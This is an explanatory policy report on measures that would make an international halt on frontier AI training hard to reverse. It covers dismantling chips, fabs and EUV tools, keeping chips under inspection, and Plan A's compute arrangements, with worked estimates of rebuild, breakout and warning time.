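# Making an AI halt hard to reverse: measures that lengthen the time needed to rebuild frontier AI

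## What would have to be rebuilt after an AI halt, and what makes a halt hard to reverse?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, together with the capacity to train them. A halt is an agreement between states to stop training more capable ones. The chips, data centers and factories behind today's models would still exist after states signed such an agreement. States could leave the equipment in place under inspection, lock it in storage, or destroy some of it and close the plants that make more. The more of the equipment survives, the sooner a state that quits or cheats can train the next model.

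No government appears to have proposed destroying AI hardware to make a halt hard to reverse. The idea comes from researchers and campaigners, and most of the evidence on how it might work comes from arms control, where states have stored, converted and destroyed missiles, centrifuges and chemical plants.

### The production chain

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The computing required for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The same brief explains that proposals for a halt concentrate on hardware because frontier AI requires a great deal of it, and it fills large buildings, which makes it easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

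The chain begins with the machines that make chips. Chipmakers project patterned light onto silicon discs called wafers, and the finest patterns require an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, or EUV tool. *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 essay, points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV tools and only the German company Carl Zeiss makes optics precise enough for them. Other machines deposit, etch and measure the layers of a chip. Japanese firms dominate the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, according to *Building the Pause Button*, an outline of the industry by the campaign group PauseAI.

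A fab is a factory that runs wafers through all these machines. The Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, the processors inside AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives that figure and adds that probably only two or three plants support the TSMC process used to make most AI chips. China is building its own supply chain. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has produced fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines, though many of these chips are defective, according to PauseAI.

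A processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor, and three firms make it, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Packaging then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC does nearly all of this packaging, using a method called CoWoS. HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027.

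Other industries depend on some of these components more than others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Supply Chain Constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, took over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging capacity by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production. Much of the remaining logic goes into smartphones, PCs and network equipment. Closing the HBM and CoWoS lines would therefore hurt AI with comparatively little damage elsewhere, while closing the logic fabs would also hurt the phone industry.

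Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Analysts use its H100 as a common unit and count other chips in "H100-equivalents". Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Frontier training requires thousands of chips to work on one model together and constantly exchange results. The cables, switches and network chips that carry this traffic make up the interconnect. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more interconnect bandwidth than inference, which means running a finished model.

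Data centers house the chips and supply them with power and cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats logic, memory and packaging as the main bottlenecks of chip production and leaves power, cooling and networking out of its estimates. Buildings and electrical equipment come from industries with many other customers, and no supplier has a monopoly like ASML's. But Scher and colleagues think a data center with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. Finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

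Rebuilding would also take people who know how to build and operate the hardware described so far, and people who know how to train a model on it. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to frontier AI research. Engineers who can build and maintain EUV tools or run an advanced fab are a separate group, and most of what they know has no use outside chipmaking.

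The last item is the finished model, a file of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, set during training. The file costs almost nothing to copy. Some developers publish their weights, and no agreement could recall every copy. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, so a halt could include deleting them. *AI Breakout Time* concedes that this would push everyone's starting point back only as far as the best published model, which it puts just six to eight months behind the leaders.

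### Why an intact halt is easy to reverse

If a halt forbade training but left data centers and teams intact, a state would need only weeks or months to return to frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at a realistic but optimistic efficiency, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which their draft would prohibit a training run. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would need under three hours, or about twelve days for a run a hundred times larger. Real projects take longer than this computing time because engineers also have to prepare data, run trials and repair faults.

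Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With a lead that short, a rival that secretly restarted first could be ahead before other states agreed on what satellite images showed. *AI Breakout Time* also stresses that a capable model helps researchers build its successor, whereas owning half the uranium for a bomb does not help a state enrich the other half. If that is right, a small head start could grow.

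The economist Thomas Schelling raised a similar worry about a world without nuclear weapons, in which every responsible government would keep a plan to rearm and might feel compelled in a crisis to do so before others did. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replies that governments would also weigh the drawbacks of rearming, and that the United States and Russia would need better relations before the world could disarm. The second point applies less to AI, because rivals might sign a halt out of alarm while trusting each other no more than before. Scher and colleagues write their draft for that situation.

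If states decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain that produces them, a country might need "a decade or more" to rebuild the infrastructure, according to Scher and colleagues. They would still keep the chips under monitoring, so that existing models can remain in use.

### A scale of reversibility

A halt could take many forms, from cutting the power to losing the knowledge of how to make chips. The table orders them roughly by how much work each would take to undo. Several examples adapt provisions in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but the ranking is an inference.

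| Step | Example for AI | What a state must do to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Operators cut power to the chips and inspectors confirm that they stay off | Restore the power |
| Stored under seal | Crews disconnect the chips and lock them in a warehouse with seals and cameras | Break the seals and reinstall the chips |
| Disabled | A remote command locks the chips | Obtain the key or defeat the lock |
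| Converted | Crews fit slow network links, so that the chips can run models but not train them | Refit a fast interconnect |
| Destroyed | Crews wreck the chips by an agreed method while inspectors watch | Buy or make new chips |
| Means of production removed | States close fabs and scrap EUV tools | Rebuild the machines, the plants and their suppliers |
| Know-how lost | Expert teams disperse and their skills fade | Train new teams and rediscover methods |

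The order is not strict. A crew might swap network cables faster than it could empty a sealed warehouse, so that form of conversion could be easier to reverse than storage. Converting a fab to other products could take much longer to undo, depending on which machines leave the building. Seals reveal tampering but don't prevent it. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities to show inspectors that someone has opened or moved something. Storage under seal is useful mainly for early detection, since reinstalling the equipment adds only a little delay.

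Disabling equipment works only if the lock is hard to bypass. PauseAI says that EUV tools already have remote kill switches, but Scher and colleagues believe that current AI chips probably contain security flaws that could let owners bypass monitoring. They expect robust on-chip controls to take another two to five years to develop.

A state with access to a working fab can replace destroyed chips. Chips typically last a few years anyway, which is why the draft treaty would also let its governing council cap annual production. Know-how is the hardest item to remove deliberately. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) makes this point about nuclear weapons, arguing that restrictions can lengthen the time a country needs to build a bomb but "cannot undo that knowledge".

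### Rebuild time, breakout time and warning time

Rebuild time runs from a state's decision to quit the agreement or cheat on it until the state has regained the capacity that the agreement removed and used it to train a prohibited model. It includes training because rebuilding a data center doesn't by itself give the state a model.

The term "breakout time" comes from the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, where it meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration estimated that the deal's limits raised it from two or three months to about twelve. A usable weapon would have taken longer, because Iran would still have had to turn the uranium into metal, build the device and fit it to a missile. Former American officials have said these steps could take about another year.

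Writers on AI have borrowed the term "breakout time" and changed its end point. Scher and colleagues measure it from when a group starts trying to create a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to when it succeeds. *AI Breakout Time* defines it as the time needed to get from the capabilities an agreement permits to gravely dangerous ones. Nobody can yet say with confidence where either end point lies. Rebuild time ends when someone has built a prohibited model, which an agreement can define by a FLOP threshold, though a model may cross that threshold without being dangerous.

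Warning time is the rebuild time that remains once others have detected the rebuilding. To see how the three differ, suppose a government destroys its AI chips, converts its fab to make phone chips, and then changes its mind.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The government secretly decides to quit |
| 2 | It breaks the agreement by starting to make AI chips at the converted fab |
| 10 | Another state detects the production |
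| 26 | A new data center is ready and training begins |
| 30 | Training of the prohibited model ends |

The rebuild time is 30 months and the warning time is 20 months. Breakout time in the AI sense is 28 months, if the model is in fact dangerous. A count like the one used for Iran would stop at month 26, when the government has the means to produce the model but has not yet produced it. If the government had only switched its chips off, it might have finished in month 4. Detection after one month would then leave three months of warning, and detection after five months would leave none.

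Analysts of the Iran deal worried that Iran might become able to produce material faster than inspectors could detect it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* argues that Iran would then, in effect, already have a nuclear weapons capability. JINSA (2022), an American advocacy think tank, put the zone of difficulty at breakout times below two months. These thresholds don't transfer to AI, where the signs of rebuilding are different, but rebuilding time must still be compared with detection time, with room left for a response. *AI Breakout Time* suggests aiming for two to three years, so that even a badly wrong estimate leaves one year for "somewhat sluggish human institutions", and acknowledges that the one-year figure is somewhat arbitrary.

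### Three tests for each measure

The first test is how many months of warning a measure adds between detection and a finished model. This can be much less than the time needed to replace what the measure removes. If new chips take three years and a new data center takes two, a state can build the data center while it waits for the chips, so demolishing the old one adds no time. A measure can also lengthen the rebuild without adding warning, if the extra months pass before anyone detects the rebuilding. Chip production does well on this test because Scher and colleagues expect rebuilding it to be slow and conspicuous.

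Cost covers the equipment, the services it would have provided and the harm to people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that components for the four big designers' chips cost about $52 billion in 2025, excluding the data centers around them. A measure that a state can reverse cheaply may also be one it can afford to accept, so measures that add more warning often cost more.

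A measure is verifiable if other states can confirm that it has happened and that nobody has undone it. Every check starts from a baseline declaration, the initial inventory of equipment. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers where available. Inspectors can compare chips with such a list and watch crews destroy them. Chips missing from the list form a residual stock, which a state could use to restart AI development without rebuilding anything. Finding them depends largely on intelligence services, domestic police and whistleblowers.

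## Who proposes dismantling AI hardware, and who would keep it?

So far, the debate over dismantling AI hardware has mainly been among people who already want AI development to slow down or stop. Some want governments to destroy the chips and the industry that makes them. Others would keep the chips running and rely on inspectors, or on a rival's ability to destroy the chips.

### The case for dismantling

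In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) argues that governments should get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He wrote the essay after seeing a documentary that, in his view, offered only two responses to dangerous AI. Governments could spy on everyone to keep the technology locked down, or let it spread and risk terrorists using it to make biological weapons. He thinks removing the hardware avoids that choice. Governments could shut the industry down without mass surveillance because most AI chips sit in data centers that are hard to hide, and the most important factories are in the United States or allied countries.

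Under his proposal, governments would compensate the companies they closed and buy back chips missing from official records, perhaps at a large mark-up. The buyback could leave fewer chips unaccounted for. Governments might still have to watch former industry workers in case some secretly started again.

Krueger expects consumers to lose little besides AI if the world reversed a decade of progress in AI hardware, because phones and laptops have hardly improved in that time. A reader of his essay asked whether he meant to close TSMC entirely, since he seemed to assume that someone would keep making phones and laptops. The cost depends heavily on the answer. AI chips make up only a small share of advanced logic production, so closing the most advanced fabs outright would mostly affect other products.

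He also thinks the measure becomes less effective every year, as chips accumulate, manufacturing knowledge spreads, and models that anyone can download improve. Any effort to collect the hardware would miss some. He fears that if governments wait until an AI disaster forces them to act, they will turn to mass surveillance or bomb data centers.

A more drastic proposal came in July 2026 from a reader commenting on the announcement of *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, is a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and it calls its recommended course Plan A. The reader asked why governments capable of so much cooperation could not simply dismantle the supply chain. In this proposal, governments would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, along with the fabs,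 the most advanced EUV tools and the equipment that makes those tools. They would also disperse the expert teams so that the companies' collective know-how disappeared.

The reader was answering a common objection to a long halt, that the agreement will eventually collapse and the race will restart where it left off. With the supply chain gone, the reader expected states to need 10 to 20 years to rebuild it and train frontier models again, even at full speed. Governments could use those years to revive the agreement. The reader did not show how they arrived at the figure. Rebuild time matters so much to this side of the debate because a fragile agreement is less dangerous if nobody can gain quickly from its collapse.

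The same reader thought governments could control hardware more easily than research, because chips, fabs and EUV machines are physical objects. Plan A relies partly on regulators to slow algorithmic progress, and the reader imagined how that might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a paper on training data that makes its AI smoother to use. The model is also smarter, and rivals copy the method before anyone objects. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and about an ocean data center that harms fish. By the time the president calls other leaders, the method is in use everywhere. The reader doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress more than twofold.

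Another reader suggested a slower approach. States would stop production of lithography machines, including the older deep ultraviolet type, and then shut down the existing ones. The stock of AI chips would shrink as the chips wore out.

### Keeping the chips under inspection

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, but they would leave most AI hardware in use, although their treaty text includes a clause on destroying chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition that finds existing chips, tracks new ones and allows clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities. Inspectors would check whether the chips there were running existing models or training new ones. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would make sure that they used only known methods.

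The coalition would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. If a state cheated, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the state's project by other means. The halt would end when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. One possible sign of this would be a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

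Scher and colleagues acknowledge that while the chips exist, a state that broke the agreement might build superintelligence before others could stop it, and that dismantling the chips could extend the time needed to build it to a decade or more. They still chose to keep the chips, partly so that today's models could stay in use and partly because governments are more likely to accept this. They are optimistic that good verification and governments willing to enforce the rules would be enough.

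For that optimism to be justified, other states would have to detect the violation, agree on what they had seen and act before training ended, all within weeks or months. Dismantling the chips would give them more time, but it would also end the services the chips provide.

Neither approach works for long if research continues freely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 after two years and fewer than 140 after six. A state rebuilding after a long halt might then be able to manage with a much smaller industry than today's, or with chips it had hidden. The estimate of 10 to 20 years seems to assume that the state would need a supply chain much like the present one.

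However, destroying chips would also slow algorithmic research. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion estimated that around 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If that is roughly right, the threefold annual gain would not continue in a world with few AI chips.

The September 2026 essay on AI breakout time would let states reach the target of two to three years by trading limits on chips against limits on models. It suggests that a pause permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 and a given number of chips per owner might leave about the same breakout time as one permitting Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. The author leans toward deleting the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's strongest models. If someone later published a model above the permitted level, the authorities would lower the chip limit to compensate. The essay does not calculate how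 many chips the target would allow, so meeting it could require anything from tighter limits to large-scale destruction of chips.

### Keeping the chips within a rival's reach

Plan A aims for a slowdown rather than a permanent halt. Its researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how the plan would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the high power use of large data centers, and expect to find about 98.5 percent of them. The chips go to licensed data centers, where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing.

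The two governments then let companies train better models under a limit that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s, they pause development when the models roughly match the best human experts, and use these models for alignment research. By then they have many more chips than they started with.

One of the plan's co-authors defends this expansion in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*. The co-author would rather get progress from more hardware than from better algorithms, because governments can guard chips, whereas algorithms leak. Spare hardware would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods.

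If an agreement collapsed after years of building, the race would resume with far more computing power than before, a danger the project calls "dry tinder". Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains why this matters most to people who are only moderately worried about AI. A faster race can barely raise the risk for someone who already gives human extinction a 99 percent chance. But if someone puts the risk at 10 percent because they expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI down, removing that shortage could raise the risk substantially.

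Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its data centers if the agreement collapsed, but each could destroy its own equipment before the other seized it. The co-author argues that more distant sites would tempt governments to fight over the data centers or leave them standing. In Forethought's description of the scheme, American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. Kokotajlo describes kill switches controlled by the rival country in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

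A state that quit would therefore lose the data centers it had built under the agreement, but both sides would keep what the co-author calls "cold storage" stashes, smaller reserves of chips in proportion to the balance of power before the deal. The size of these reserves would largely determine the rebuild time, and the co-author does not specify it. If a reserve were large enough for a frontier training run, its owner could be competing at the frontier again within months, with better algorithms than it had when it signed.

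The scheme also depends on equipment working and leaders acting as planned during a crisis. By contrast, crews who dismantle chips at the start of an agreement can take their time, and inspectors can check the result. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a related objection, that the plan explains how each country could destroy the other's computing power but lacks procedures for making decisions together.

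The project's stricter alternative is Plan S, a full shutdown of AI development. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that the project rejected it because the agreement would probably become unstable, and governments would be more likely to stay in if AI kept improving and people shared in the gains. The project's team estimates about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. Alexander adds that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, keep accumulating during a long wait.

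*Five counterintuitive insights* gives a well-run ten-year Plan A a 95 percent chance of leading to a great future. It gives a ten-year slowdown with harsh limits on computing and no exception for safety research 50 percent, and no slowdown 20 percent. These are one co-author's personal guesses, but they show how much this group values the work that advanced AI could do during the delay. Krueger and the reader who proposed dismantling care more about the delay itself. An even chance of collapse within a decade could be a reason either to finish the work quickly, as Plan A intends, or to make sure that a collapse does little damage.

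### The dispute over hidden chips and costs

Someone who appears to belong to the AI Futures Project replied that dismantling would be a variant of Plan S and was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A". Their main concern was a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would gain little while everyone else had far more but could lead the world if everyone else had destroyed theirs. By 2040, such a project might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years away from automating AI research.

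The reader thought governments frightened enough to destroy their own EUV machines would be unlikely to cheat. The reader gave spies a better than 70 percent chance of exposing a secret project, which other states would then probably bomb. The reader also believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, and that a secret project could not buy replacements. The reader conceded that an AI able to build an invincible army of nanobots in a basement, without any industry, would be a disaster. But if the AI first had to build robots, chips and drones, other states in a world without advanced computing would very likely notice. Under Plan A, by contrast, the AI's owners could connect it to a huge robot economy that already existed.

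Scher and colleagues also think a single data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, and the project's median estimate is that China could divert only about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power. But a government could keep spare chips switched off until it needed them, which would weaken the point about chips wearing out. Fear may not prevent cheating either. As another participant pointed out, each government could gain power by secretly building an AI more capable than would be best for everyone. Dismantling would make the baseline declaration more important, because each undeclared chip would be worth more.

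The participants also disagreed about how much dismantling would cost. The reader first guessed that it would cost at most twice as much as the stock market crash under Plan A. Another participant objected that delaying enormous economic growth by a hundred years must cost more than twice as much as delaying it by ten, especially since Plan A allows considerable growth during the delay. The reader accepted the point about long-term growth but maintained that investors would panic in either case, and estimated that the initial crash under Plan A would be 30 to 50 percent as large as under full dismantling. These guesses about share prices leave out the harm to people who need chips for other purposes.

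A contributor from Lightcone, whose staff helped produce *AI 2040*, favors either Plan S or a version of Plan A that restricts the supply of computing power instead of expanding it. Algorithms would still improve, but slowly, and the contributor thinks the restrictions alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Such restrictions would leave much less "dry tinder" than Plan A without requiring states to destroy all their AI hardware.

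### Where governments stand

Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and proposed starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. Existing government controls limit who may buy AI chips. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on building data centers, which would stop only new construction. Krueger presents his own proposal as going further than that.

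Any agreement would also have to settle how the United States and China compare afterwards. Alexander expects China to welcome an enforced tie because it is behind. Mowshowitz relays the objection that China might accept equality but would reject an agreement that preserved an American lead, while the United States would insist on keeping its lead. Dismantling the whole supply chain would come closer to a tie than Plan A's reserves, which would reflect the old balance of power. Dismantling might therefore be easier for China to accept and harder for the United States.

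The essay on breakout time was rushed out before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September 2026. After the meeting, Reuters reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which by itself doesn't commit either of them to any limit on hardware.

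## How is rebuild time calculated, and how much of it is warning?

Figures such as "a decade or more" are rough judgments because the parts of the calculation are uncertain, and estimating them is harder than combining them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists as an open question how long a state would need to make its own AI chips, build a data center or reach a given level of capability.

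### The longest path sets the total

A state that has lost everything must obtain chipmaking tools, equip a fab, make chips, build a data center and train a model. A fab can't make chips before its tools arrive, and training can't start without chips. But builders can put up the data center while engineers are still equipping the fab, so the two durations don't add up. What counts is the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another, which project planners call the critical path:

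rebuild time = the longer of (time to obtain chips, time to build a data center) + training time

Suppose new tools take 30 months, equipping the fab takes another 12, and the fab then makes 10,000 H100-equivalents a month for 10 months. Building a data center takes 24 months, and training takes 2. These durations are invented to illustrate how the total depends on each stage.

| What the state still has | Months to obtain chips | Months to build a data center | Months to train | Total |
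|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52 | 24 | 2 | 54 |
| Data centers | 52 | 0 | 2 | 54 |
| Tools and fab | 10 | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| Tools, fab and data centers | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 hidden chips in a working data center | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

How much rebuild time a measure adds depends on which other measures states adopt with it. Demolishing the data centers adds 14 months if the fab survives, but nothing if the fab is gone. Recruiting and training experts would likewise determine the total rebuild time only if it took longer than everything else done at the same time.

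The model overstates the total when it treats each task as finished before the next begins. In the fourth row, the state waits ten months for 100,000 chips and then trains for two months. It could instead start training after about four and a half months, with the 44,000 chips it has by then. Training would take longer, but the state would finish in just under nine months instead of twelve.

### How long the training run takes

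The last step has a formula:

training time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilization)

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below their rated speed. Utilization is the share of that speed they achieve. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by the H100's rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization in a cost estimate, which would give each chip about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second.

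In September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run a year later. Developers have probably exceeded it without publishing a figure. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* estimates 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, though he infers this from hardware and prices, not from anything Anthropic has disclosed.

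| H100-equivalents | Run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 8 days | 21 days | 1,100 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 58 days | 150 days | 160 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 1.6 years | 4.1 years | 16 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 16 years | 41 years | 1.6 megawatts |

The top row corresponds to the largest data center that Epoch AI knows of, an Amazon site in New Carlisle that serves Anthropic. The other power figures scale down from it. A bigger cluster would let a cheating state finish sooner, but it would draw more power and be easier to find.

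Small changes in the assumptions alter these times by a factor of about two. At 30 percent utilization, the time rises from 58 days to 97. Training with 16-bit numbers, which the H100 processes at half the speed, would also double the time. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, used the slower 16-bit speed and still found that one data center could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month.

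The formula covers only the final training run. Large AI companies also spend a lot of computing power on experiments to find out which training methods work, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports. A state whose engineers remember the methods could skip many of these experiments.

The choice of end point affects rebuild time far more than any of this. If the end point is the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 1,000 chips would reach it in 12 days.

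### Chips that escape the agreement

A state with a large enough residual stock of chips needs only a building with enough power to start training, so destroying every declared chip and closing every fab would not lengthen its rebuild time.

The AI Futures Project's model, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates how many chips might escape a deal. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. Its 80 percent interval is that China obtains between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The project says that its team members had different intuitions and that it remains quite uncertain. The median is as high as 1.5 million H100-equivalents because the scenario's deal begins when the world has many more chips than today. The estimate does not allow for the chance that someone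 finds the chips later.

Chipmakers had sold about 20.2 million H100-equivalents through 2025, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. Hiding the same 0.1 percent of that stock would leave a state with about 20,000 chips, enough for a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP in a little over nine months. Hiding 1.4 percent would leave it with about 280,000, enough for the same run in three weeks. Even if inspectors accounted for more than 98 percent of the world's chips, a state holding the rest could train a frontier model within a month.

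Estimates of chip smuggling give some idea of how uncertain such counts are. An April 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the country's computing power. Those chips probably belong to many owners, and Beijing could choose to declare them. But if analysts can't narrow the number to within a factor of five, inspectors would struggle to tell whether a declaration was complete.

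The hidden chips could be spread across several buildings. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes. Both companies could use fast links between their sites, which a secret project might find harder to arrange.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing Plan A, say that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that owners could declare. Outsiders can confirm much less than that. *Largest AI Data Center* describes a public dataset that covered 26 percent of the world's capacity in March 2026, although its compilers were looking mainly for the biggest sites. Inspectors would depend on owners and sales records for much of the rest.

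### Better algorithms and old weights

A hidden stock of 1,000 chips can be a threat even if training on it would initially take 16 years. At the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms mentioned earlier, a run that starts three years later needs one twenty-seventh of the FLOP, so the same chips finish it in about seven months.

The threefold rate is near the bottom of current estimates. Ho and colleagues found it in 2024 for the main stage of training, using models from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, or roughly threefold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. This supports the training estimate only indirectly, because it measures the price of running models rather than training them. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive,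 Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers newer models and includes the later stages of training. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with record-low computing. The computing needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. The forecast for the following year is a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. This is called catch-up progress, and it is the relevant kind for a rebuilding state, which only has to match a model that someone has already built.

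Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds estimates of the yearly improvement in training efficiency that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, and it calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because some trend lines are based on only a handful of models. Comparing just two models can give an implausible rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation, which would be an improvement of more than 200 million-fold if it continued at that rate for a year.

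A secret project might finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms before starting its run, because a run that takes years today could later take months. It finishes earliest if it starts when the run would take 1/ln(r) years, where r is the factor by which algorithms improve each year. If they improve threefold a year, that is about 11 months. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* applies a similar argument to companies, which can wait for cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions. The next table applies the calculation to 1,000 hidden chips and a model that needs 5×10²⁶ FLOP today.

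| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Length of a run started after three years | Earliest finish, counted from today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 years | 16 years |
| 2-fold | 2 years | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | 7 months | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold | 6 days | 2.0 years |
| 20-fold | 17 hours | 1.6 years |

The lower rows assume that rapid progress would continue for years after a halt. That is doubtful, because some improvements work much better at large scale, and a project without much hardware would have trouble discovering them. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. A University of Chicago team likewise found, in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, that the biggest past advances took large amounts of computing to develop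 and validate.

But much recent progress may come from better training data, and old models can help produce it. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training computation. A secret project could distill any strong model whose weights it had stored or downloaded.

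Stored weights can shorten rebuild time in other ways too. A state that has kept a prohibited model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model. If it has only a weaker model's weights, its engineers can continue training from there. Nesov thinks that OpenAI probably built o3 and GPT-5.1 on the base model it had trained for GPT-4o. If he is right, OpenAI kept improving its products for more than a year without repeating the most expensive stage of training.

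Better algorithms let a state do more while staying below a fixed FLOP limit, but they don't change how quickly it reaches that limit. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train according to Scher and colleagues, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. An agreement meant to prevent a certain level of capability would have to keep lowering its limit as algorithms improve.

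### From rebuild time to usable margin

Other states need some of the warning time to react, and only what is left over is usable margin:

warning time = rebuild time − time to detection

usable margin = warning time − time to respond

Time to detection, like rebuild time, is measured from the decision to quit or cheat. The time to respond includes checking the evidence, agreeing on what it means and acting on it. In the earlier example of a converted phone-chip fab, there were 20 months of warning. If governments need a year to respond, the usable margin is 8 months. If they need two years, the margin is minus 4 months, and the model is finished before they have responded.

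A state that withdraws openly gives the most warning, because the time to detection is zero. If the agreement requires notice, the warning can exceed the rebuild time. Withdrawing openly also lets the state work faster, since it can order equipment in its own name and build at full size. In the first table's case where the fab is still standing, an open withdrawal gives 26 months of warning.

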